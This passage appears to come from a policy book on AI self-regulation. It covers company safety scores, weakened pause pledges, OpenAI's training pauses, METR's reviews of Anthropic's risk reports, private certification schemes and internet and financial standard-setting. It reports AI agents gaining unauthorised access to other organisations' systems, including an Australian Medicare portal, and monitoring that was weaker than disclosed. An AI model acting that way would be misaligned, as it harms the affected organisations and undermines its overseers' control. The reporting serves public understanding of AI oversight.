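Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the promise on model weights into three indicators: whether a company describes its cybersecurity for weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and restricts access to staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

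The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The association may have helped its members comply, since it publishes technical guidance partly for that purpose, or the companies that took safety more seriously may have been the ones that joined. Some of the other companies also develop few models, so they have little to do to keep a promise to guard model weights.

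Companies scored lowest on model weight security. Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% in their summary, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% elsewhere, which is too high to fit the company scores it reports.) A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company might have excellent security without disclosing it, since a detailed description could help a thief. However, at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose more without much danger.

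High scores can also be misleading. All 16 companies report what their models can do, but they would do that anyway to attract customers. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated content, partly because those that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that make them averaged 84%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

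The study can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no record of what the companies would have done without them. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the commitments, and apart from the one on public reporting, companies had not promised to publish evidence that they were keeping them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing the steps they have taken and what they changed as a result.

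The *AI Safety Index* covers more than promises to the White House. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The experts used public material and the companies' survey answers, up to June 3, 2026. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic scored 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind 2.01 (C), on a scale where 4 is an A. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

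The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information but only a D+ for existential safety, which concerns its plans for keeping extremely capable AI under control. Six of the nine companies graded got an F in that domain, according to the institute's two-page summary. The best companies are therefore much better at disclosing what they do than at showing that it would be enough to keep such AI under control.

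These grades are opinions. Each expert weighted the indicators as they saw fit, the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, and several panel members have publicly called for stricter regulation. Wang and colleagues' scores are easier to check, but they are older and measure disclosure more than safety. Both studies still ranked the same three companies highest and found wide differences between companies that had made similar promises. These differences are a problem for self-regulation because the public is also exposed to the careless companies.

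### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

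According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach a danger threshold, and some have made such a pause depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

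Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism, because the company had presented itself as more careful than its competitors. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including that the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy drops Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed flexibility. He also argued that it can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier, and pointed to costly choices such as strict filters on biology and a delay to its Mythos model.

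Conditional promises are defensible when the danger is misuse, because an attacker needs only one model that will help. If a rival's model already gives that help freely, a second company's filters will stop very few attacks but still inconvenience its customers.

This reasoning doesn't apply to accidents or loss of control. In those cases each company's model is a separate source of danger, so one company's safeguards protect people just as much when a rival has none. A clause that loosens safeguards of every kind because a competitor is careless therefore removes protection that still works.

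Conditional promises also have a collective problem. If every company may relax its safeguards when the least careful one does, that company can set the standard for all of them, even if it has signed nothing. Companies then face the same prisoner's dilemma as the governments in the invented example of the two countries. A unilateral promise to stop was an attempt to escape it, but by mid-2026 the leading companies had decided that they could not keep one.

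### Two pauses at OpenAI

A few weeks later, in August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused parts of its training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any development over safety. It had recently dealt with a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which autonomous AI agents took part. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused because it had judged that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which its Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing.

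OpenAI's own staff found that a model had crossed a threshold, and the company accepted a two-week delay that no regulator had ordered. This is the best evidence so far that a safety framework can restrain a company. But OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September 11 it had launched GPT-6 Astra, and outsiders had to take its word that the delay had been long enough.

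In a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

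According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also reviews a model before staff begin to use it and again before release. Some of these measures are expensive. Safety monitoring has a 20% compute cost, according to the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

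The most ambitious change is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Ordinary frameworks let development go ahead unless a test finds danger, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. OpenAI still both writes and judges its own safety argument. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities appear in ways that are hard to predict.

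Anthropic did not join the August pause. It argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, and cited a 186-page risk report. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later raised the idea of a coordinated pause among rival companies, although agreement looked difficult.

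A joint pause would address companies' fear of falling behind, but competitors who agree to hold back products may breach competition law, and a company outside the agreement would gain from it. Siddiqui also reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT plan. The shortage means that a company can give up less by pausing than it seems to, and outsiders can't easily work out how much, though it doesn't show that the safety concerns were insincere.

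### Incidents, and when people heard about them

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed failures that outsiders might never have found. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic reported in July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents, and disclosed a fourth in September.

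Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found four incidents. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and identified three. The search missed one set of transcripts, which contained the fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' safety claims. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

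Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its own mistake, but it took about seven months to learn what had happened in January, and it found out because it was preparing for an outside review. Incident counts are also a poor way to compare companies. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will find more incidents than one that doesn't look, so a company that reports none may be more dangerous.

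The Australian case was worse in one respect, because the victim was a government and it learned of the breach so late. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

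Delay matters even when a breach does little damage, because the system's owner needs to know about it to close the gap and check what happened to the data. A company that discloses voluntarily also chooses when to disclose and how to word it. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from that letter. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better.

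### How much outside reviewers can see

METR's reviews offer the closest look outsiders have had at the companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. METR has since published the most about Anthropic, which prepares risk reports and lets METR review parts of them.

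In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research and development. It agreed with the conclusion but not the reasoning. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on that argument alone, but other evidence, including its own tests, suggested the model wasn't capable enough.

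In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict on the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's review of Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

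If a model is safe because its abilities are limited, that protection will fade as models improve. The review therefore gives some reassurance about 2026 but not much about later years. It also weakens Anthropic's argument against a pause, which rested on the company's safeguards. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

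The terms have since improved. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work. It also gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, as the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported. METR published the results of this closer access on November 5 in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

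Reasonable people could disagree about whether a model had crossed such a threshold, and under self-regulation no outside body has the authority to decide. Anthropic wrote the threshold, and the contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous report. Anthropic also judges whether its models have reached the threshold. METR can publish a different view, but it can't make the company act on it.

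Readers can't fully check METR's view either. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other AI developers. That may well be true, and if so the secrecy has a safety benefit. A government inspector could see such evidence in confidence and still have the power to act on it.

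Former employees have also publicly criticized the companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

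Two resignations are thin evidence about companies with thousands of employees. Most employees stayed, though people who stay have jobs and shares to protect. Robinson's complaint carries particular weight because his job was to describe OpenAI's safety to outsiders. Still, the public can check little in a general warning, and confidentiality may keep former employees from giving the details that would help.

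Companies have responded to the pressure partly with new promises. On September 29, six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump that covers internal controls, independent audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". The audits could go well beyond the 2023 commitments, depending on who chooses the auditors and whether anyone publishes the findings. If the findings aren't published, anyone who repeats Wang and colleagues' study will have the same trouble telling whether a company broke a promise or kept it without disclosing that it had.

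### State laws that make promises binding

Some of these promises have had legal force in California since January 2026. The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

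New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two laws but adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

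These laws build on self-regulation. California requires a company to publish how much risk it considers acceptable and holds the company to that standard, but does not set the standard itself. The company can still change its standard if it publishes any important change and gives its reasons. This requirement would not have stopped the companies from weakening their promises to pause, but it makes such changes harder to hide.

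This approach has the perverse effect of placing a demanding legal duty on a company that writes a demanding framework and very little on one that writes a vague framework. Companies can also separate what the law requires from what they promise voluntarily. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its wider practices, some of which go beyond the law.

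Anthropic has a separate compliance document too, and Calvin complained that it contains no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. OpenAI's version applies to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases. This gap is significant because the August pause concerned a model OpenAI had not yet released, and the September pause began with a research model.

Fines of this size can't do much to deter companies by themselves. For a company that only just meets New York's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The company in the earlier invented example saved $2 billion by leaving out a safeguard, and a $1 million fine wouldn't change its decision. Companies probably worry more about bad publicity, lawsuits and attention from other regulators, and a public finding that a company broke the law could lead to all three.

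The companies now ask for legislation, though not all of their proposals would add regulation. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements and supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. It also wants the leading developers to write industry standards, with or without government support. Anthropic backed SB 53 and, according to Amodei, argued for a stronger version. But it also gave Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz judged that draft not clearly better than passing no bill.

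Illinois's audits should help outsiders most, since an auditor can ask for evidence that a company would never publish. Their value will depend on how independent the auditors are of the companies that pay them. The reporting deadlines have a narrower effect. Two weeks is far better than the three months Australia waited, but California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a breach with minor effects might not count. The report would also go to a California agency, and none of the three laws requires a company to tell a foreign government that its agents have broken into that government's systems.

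## Private standard-setting, from the internet to AI

Illinois will require audits of AI companies from 2028, but it lets them write their own safety frameworks. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the American policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) set out a more ambitious scheme, in which private bodies licensed by a government would write the standards and check that companies meet them.

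### The case for private governance

Regulators usually know less about a complicated technology than the firms they oversee and tend to defer to them. Ball thinks a specialised private body could narrow this gap, and he expects it to move faster than government. Developers adjust their models almost weekly, and anyone overseeing them will probably need advanced AI tools, which government agencies are slow to adopt. His main example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties in Congress have supported the controls, yet the agency is short of money and works with outdated computer systems. Ball concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes hired able experts, so governments can sometimes compete for talent.

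Companies also need someone to pass safety information between them. Competitors who share it directly risk an antitrust investigation. They also may not trust a government agency that could use what it learns against them. Ball thinks a neutral private body would win their trust more easily, and notes that the Frontier Model Forum already does some of this work.

Ball's political argument is that a single national regulator would give lawyers, doctors, teachers, bankers and media companies, whose income AI threatens, one place to lobby. A profession might, for example, seek a rule requiring one of its licensed members to review any AI output that competes with its work. Ball wants elected legislatures to settle such conflicts openly. He also asks why people who distrust monopolies elsewhere accept a government monopoly on regulation. The worry about concentrated power applies to companies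 too, since a handful already control frontier AI. Private overseers would limit that control only if they were independent of those companies.

Ball sees no current path to a global regulator because the United States and China are rivals and he doubts that anyone could enforce worldwide limits on AI without monitoring how everyone uses it. He would rather build a working system in the United States that other countries could adopt, and he expects private bodies to operate across borders more easily than governments do. His point about surveillance is strongest for rules on using AI. Rules on training frontier models would need less surveillance because inspectors could check the hardware instead.

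### How Ball's scheme would work

The scheme depends on tort law, which lets people sue whoever wrongfully caused them injury or loss. Ball proposes to protect developers from some of these lawsuits if they accept oversight.

1. A legislature authorises a government commission to license private standards bodies. Applicants must show technical and legal competence and independence from the AI industry.
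2. Each licensed body publishes its own technical standards for safety and security.
3. A developer may ask one of these bodies to certify that it meets the standards. It can also stay out of the scheme.
4. The body audits each developer it has certified once a year.
5. While certified, a developer has a "safe harbour". People whom someone else harms by misusing its model can't sue the developer in tort.
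6. The developer loses this protection if the body withdraws its certificate for breaking the standards. The protection also doesn't cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct.
7. The commission regularly audits the private bodies and decides whether to renew their licences. It can revoke the licence of a body that has been negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's breaches.

The safe harbour protects a certified company from lawsuits only over other people's misuse of its model. If a criminal used the model to defraud thousands of people, the victims could sue the criminal but not the company. They could still sue the company if the model escaped from its test environment and began defrauding people. The safe harbour would therefore not cover the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests.

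Ball defends the safe harbour by comparing AI to the telephone network and the electricity grid. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company, and he thinks no firm could pay for everything people do with a technology as general as intelligence. He also thinks courts are a poor place to set safety standards, because judges and juries without technical training would write the first ones in whatever cases came up, and plaintiffs would sue the richest company instead of the most careless. Only about half of what American defendants pay in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

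However, Ball's outline has no equivalent of the vaccine scheme. A fraud victim who can't find the criminal, or who finds one with no money, would get nothing. Ball suggests ending or weakening the protection above some level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage, which would help in the worst cases.

The scheme also attracts only developers that fear lawsuits. If courts rejected most misuse claims, the safe harbour would be worth little, and companies might not bother with certification. A foreign developer beyond the reach of American courts would have even less reason to join. Ball accepts that some firms may prefer the existing system and sees their choice as a useful test of which system works better. But that would test which system suits companies, which might well not be the one the public prefers.

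### Shopping for a lenient certifier

A developer that can choose its certifier has a reason to pick a lenient one. The same incentive did great damage in credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled home loans into securities and needed high ratings to sell them, because government rules and investors' own policies steered many buyers towards highly rated debt. The banks paid for the ratings and could switch agencies if they expected a better one elsewhere. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it.

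Like Ball's certifiers, the rating agencies were private firms whose judgements had official standing, and they competed for the business of the companies they judged. They also had reputations to protect, which Ball counts among the advantages of private governance. This didn't stop them from issuing lax ratings, partly because those ratings looked accurate while house prices kept rising. AI certification could have the same problem, because if the danger is a rare catastrophe, a careless certifier may have a spotless record until one occurs.

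Ball anticipates the objection that companies would choose lax certifying bodies. When the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer that body certified loses its safe harbour, including those that did nothing wrong. Companies therefore have reason to avoid a lax body, because another client's failure could end their protection too. The rating agencies' customers faced no such collective penalty.

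This should help, but how much depends on the chance of revocation and what a developer would lose from it. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $50 million a year, and there is a 1% chance each year that the commission revokes the certifier's licence. The developer then does better with a strict certifier only if losing the safe harbour would cost it more than $5 billion. A commission that never revokes a licence would not deter anyone, but revoking one could be hard if most leading developers had chosen the same certifier, because it would expose all of them to lawsuits at once. Ball himself calls the power a blunt instrument and wants the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct.

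Ball also suggests safeguards for the certifiers' staff, many of whom would come from the AI industry. They might have to sell their shares in AI companies, and recent employees of those companies might be barred from a certifier's board. These rules would not change who pays the certifier. A legislature could have the commission assign each developer a certifier, paid from a common fund. This would stop developers from shopping around for a certifier, but it would also remove much of the competition that Ball values.

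### The internet as a precedent

The internet is the best-known case of private bodies making rules for the whole world. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites it as proof that self-organised governance can last internationally.

Many of the standards that let computers exchange data come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which dates from 1986. Anyone may take part. Someone drafts a proposal, and a working group debates it, largely by email, until its chair finds "rough consensus", meaning that the group has dealt with the serious objections even if a few people still disagree. Senior engineers review the draft before the IETF publishes it. *IETF Mission Statement* (Alvestrand, 2004) describes standards as based on the participants' engineering judgement and on practical experience, which the engineers call "running code".

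The internet engineer Scott Bradner (2015) explained to students at Harvard that participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) speak for themselves, and that a government official's proposal gets no more consideration than anyone else's. He added that some people see the lack of formal government input as a problem. The IETF can't force anyone to use its standards, and says it does not "control, or even patrol" the internet.

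Names and addresses need more central control, because two websites can't share one name. For years the computer scientist Jon Postel kept the central list of addresses under contracts with a US defence research agency. By 1998 this arrangement was under strain because businesses depended on the system, trademark owners were fighting people who had registered their brands as website names, and a growing share of users lived outside the United States.

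In *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, called for a private non-profit corporation to take over their management. It wanted the new body to keep the system stable, promote competition, make policy from the bottom up and represent the internet's users. The agency stressed that its plan covered only names and addresses and did not set up internet "governance". The resulting body, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), filed its founding papers in California that September, according to ICANNWiki's *ICANN Historical Timeline*. The Commerce Department approved its creation in October, according to Berkman Klein Center's *The Formation of ICANN*.

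The US government kept control for another 18 years. ICANN worked under a federal contract, and Verisign, the company that maintains the internet's master list of top-level domains such as .com, needed the government's permission to change the list. Critics, including some members of Congress, called ending this arrangement a giveaway that could help authoritarian governments take control, and four states sued to stop it. They failed, and the contract expired on October 1, 2016, without disrupting the internet. According to NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition* (2016), ICANN and Verisign had first spent 90 days testing a parallel system that did not need government approval.

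Governments endorsed this model again in December 2025, when they reviewed two decades of UN policy on the information society. In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), they agreed that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder", meaning that companies, engineers and civil society take part alongside governments. They also made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, although it is a place for discussion and makes no binding rules. Some delegations put more weight on state sovereignty, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*, but the assembly adopted the text by consensus and set the next review for 2035.

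ICANN's history supports a scheme like Ball's better than it supports self-regulation. A government defined a narrow job, chose a private body to do it, supervised that body for 18 years and withdrew only after testing the alternative. Kerry and colleagues also warn against applying the precedent too broadly, because AI raises far more questions of public policy than connecting computers does. They want policymakers and a wider range of other people involved. They add that engineers had to retrofit security and privacy to the internet because the original design neglected them.

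### Why networks follow some standards and neglect others

A network that ignores the internet's basic standards can't exchange data with other networks, so it loses most of its usefulness. Once most networks have adopted a standard, the rest follow for their own sake, just as drivers keep to the side of the road that everyone else uses. The IETF can manage without inspectors or fines because a network that breaks with the common standard only hurts itself, whereas in the invented example of two countries and their AI safeguards, a country gained by cheating.

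Network operators behave differently when a standard mainly protects other people. Every packet of data carries a sender's address, but the basic system doesn't check that the address is genuine. An attacker can send requests to many servers using the victim's address, so that the replies go to the victim and overwhelm it. In 2018, one such attack hit GitHub, a site that hosts software code, with 1.35 terabits of data per second.

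Network operators can help prevent this by blocking outgoing packets whose sender address doesn't belong to their network. The IETF has recommended this filtering since 2000. But as Korczyński and Nosyk explain in *Source Address Validation* (2023), an operator that filters pays for the work and can still be attacked from elsewhere, while other networks get the benefit. Hardin's factory owner faces the same problem on a larger scale.

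In *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, Luckie, Beverly and colleagues measured how many networks block outgoing packets with forged addresses. Volunteers ran a program that tried to send such packets from whatever network they were using. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the networks tested let some through, and filtering had not measurably increased in a decade. The researchers sent 1,877 private emails to operators whose networks had failed the test. Operators fixed the problem at the same rate after the emails stopped, so the emails had probably made no difference.

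Public promises to filter did little better. Most members of MANRS, an initiative for network operators, have made one. Among members' networks, 11% let forged packets out when the members had probably run the test themselves, compared with 25% when visitors had probably run it. The rate for networks in general was 22%. The samples are small, at roughly 100 networks each, and the researchers inferred who had run each test from technical clues. Even so, the gap is a reason to be wary of relying on tests that companies run on themselves. Outsiders also have trouble checking this kind of compliance, because the most reliable test needs someone inside the network. METR had a similar difficulty with AI companies, and learned more once Anthropic let METR's staff in.

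Progress still looks slow 25 years after the IETF's recommendation. CAIDA (2025), the research centre that runs the tests, found no improvements in the United States and Canada in September 2025. One network that it had first found sending forged addresses in 2016 was still sending them. These results cover only one month and one region.

Incentives don't fully explain why operators fail to filter traffic. Operators protect themselves when they block incoming packets with forged addresses from inside their own network, yet Luckie and colleagues found that at least two-thirds of the networks tested didn't block them. Some operators lack the time or knowledge to maintain filters, and others believe they have filters everywhere but have never checked. The researchers therefore think the most promising remedy is for manufacturers to sell equipment with filtering switched on by default. A few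 manufacturers can change what thousands of operators do, just as a safeguard built into an AI model reaches everyone who uses it through the developer.

They also suggest making operators liable for attacks that start on their networks. One obstacle is that American law generally doesn't hold networks responsible for traffic that merely passes through them, which leaves operators with little reason to filter it. Ball admires much the same protection in the phone system, but his scheme avoids this problem by making the protection conditional. An AI developer would get safe harbour only if it met a standard of care, so it would benefit from protecting third parties.

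AI standards are likely to divide along the same lines. Companies have a commercial interest in making models that work with other firms' software and don't embarrass their customers, so they will probably adopt standards for these things without much pressure. But a filter that stops a model from helping to make a biological weapon mostly protects people who aren't the company's customers. Adoption of that kind of safeguard is more likely to resemble the 25 years of neglect of address filters than the success of the internet's basic standards.

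### The offer at Évian

At a lunch on June 17, 2026, during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, the heads of several AI companies asked governments to join them in setting standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, as quoted in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).

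The lunch was private, and most of what the public knows about it comes from anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC. According to these sources, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead it. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing models and analyze their risks impartially. The leaders made no binding commitments.

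Reports differ on what Amodei wanted to do about China. According to The Next Web, he proposed cooperation on access to frontier models and on a trade in chips that would exclude China. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reported that the executives wanted China kept out of the coalition itself, which it compared to a NATO for AI. Both outlets relied on CNBC's sources, so it is unclear which version is right.

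A government can refuse to sell China chips and still agree with it on how to test a dangerous model. If China were outside the coalition, the standards would miss most of the frontier developers that are not American. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation among countries that already trust each other, which is a reason to start small. But experience gives little support to the common fear that China would bend the standards to suit itself. Kerry (2024) reports in *Small Yards, Big Tents* that people who worked alongside Chinese participants in international standards bodies often found them constructive. When Chinese participants did try to game the process, they mostly failed because the other experts weeded out weak proposals.

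Other members could reasonably worry that a US-led body would give Washington still more say over which AI their citizens can use. Five days before the lunch, the US government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic had disabled them worldwide to comply. A US-led coalition could create, on an international scale, the concentration of government control over AI that Ball wanted to avoid.

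### Wheeler's reply

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote the Brookings article in reply to the companies. He thought the G7 should accept their offer only if governments and civil society helped write the standards and someone enforced them, because companies can treat a voluntary standard as a suggestion.

AI companies are already working together on protocols that let models use outside software and let AI agents communicate. Wheeler also wanted standards for how the companies behave, such as giving smaller developers fair access to computing power, with audits to check compliance. His main concern is competition, so his proposals would do less about catastrophic risks. But the same two conditions would make sense for safety standards.

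In Kerry's view, the established standards bodies move faster than governments and are usually better informed, but most charities and small firms lack the skills or money to take an active part in them. Many of the bodies also fund themselves by selling their standards, which makes it harder for the public to read them. Kerry suggests making standards of particular public importance free to access and giving grants to civil society groups that want to take part.

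For enforcement, Wheeler points to two bodies that set standards for finance. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering, and FATF took on terrorist financing in 2001. Its members assess each other's laws and publish lists of countries that fall short. Banks elsewhere become wary of dealing with a listed country, which gives its government a strong reason to improve. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets minimum levels of capital, the owners' funds that absorb a bank's losses. National regulators impose those minimums on their own banks.

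The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of leading economies, set up the Basel Committee in 1974, after the failure of a German bank disrupted international markets. Wheeler writes that G7 leaders created it after the 2008 crisis, but that crisis led to Basel III, a stricter set of capital rules. The correct date makes the precedent less encouraging about speed, because the committee didn't agree its first capital standard until 1988. An AI standards body that took 14 years to produce its first important rule would be far too slow.

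Basel also shows that an enforceable standard can be a bad one. Basel II, which the committee published in 2004, let regulators set a bank's capital requirement partly according to the grades that credit-rating agencies gave its investments. The largest banks could use their own risk models instead. These private judgements turned out to be badly wrong, and giving them legal force spread the error. Governments that write a private AI standard into law would need to keep enough expertise of their own to notice when it is failing.

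Governments and their regulators, not private companies, run both of Wheeler's models, the FATF and the Basel Committee. Banks lobby and advise. China has belonged to the FATF since 2007 and the Basel Committee since 2009, so the two bodies are precedents for enforcement but not for a coalition that excludes China.

The FATF's blacklist works because banks need to deal with other banks, which makes exclusion expensive. AI developers similarly need advanced chips, data centres and customers. Governments could require certification to buy the chips or sell AI services in their markets, and developers who wanted access to those markets would have to comply wherever they were based. Such a rule would not affect someone running an open-weight model on their own computer, because they have already downloaded everything they need.

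## The deep seabed and outer space

Tom Wheeler's models for AI standards, the FATF and the Basel Committee, depend on governments that already control the banks in their territory. No government has such control over the deep seabed or outer space. States have spent about 60 years working out what companies may do there and who should profit, so their experience is a good test of what legal status as a commons achieves.

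### Pardo's proposal and the terms of 1982

Polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, lie on the deep ocean floor, mainly in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone of the Pacific. In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned the General Assembly that the countries with the best technology might divide the seabed among themselves and put weapons on it. He wanted states to declare it the common heritage of mankind and let an international agency control the mining. He estimated that by 1975 the agency could have $5 billion a year to spend on poor countries. Much of that would have come from offshore oil that coastal states later claimed.

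The General Assembly adopted the common heritage principle in December 1970 by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The United States voted in favour. Governments gave up little by supporting it, because no one was mining the deep seabed and the declaration left the detailed rules to a later treaty.

That treaty was the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which states completed in 1982. Its Part XI created the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to license mining, and gave it a mining business of its own, the Enterprise, which would work on humanity's behalf. Several of the terms were unacceptable to the United States and other industrial countries:

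- Mining companies had to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not buy the equivalent elsewhere.
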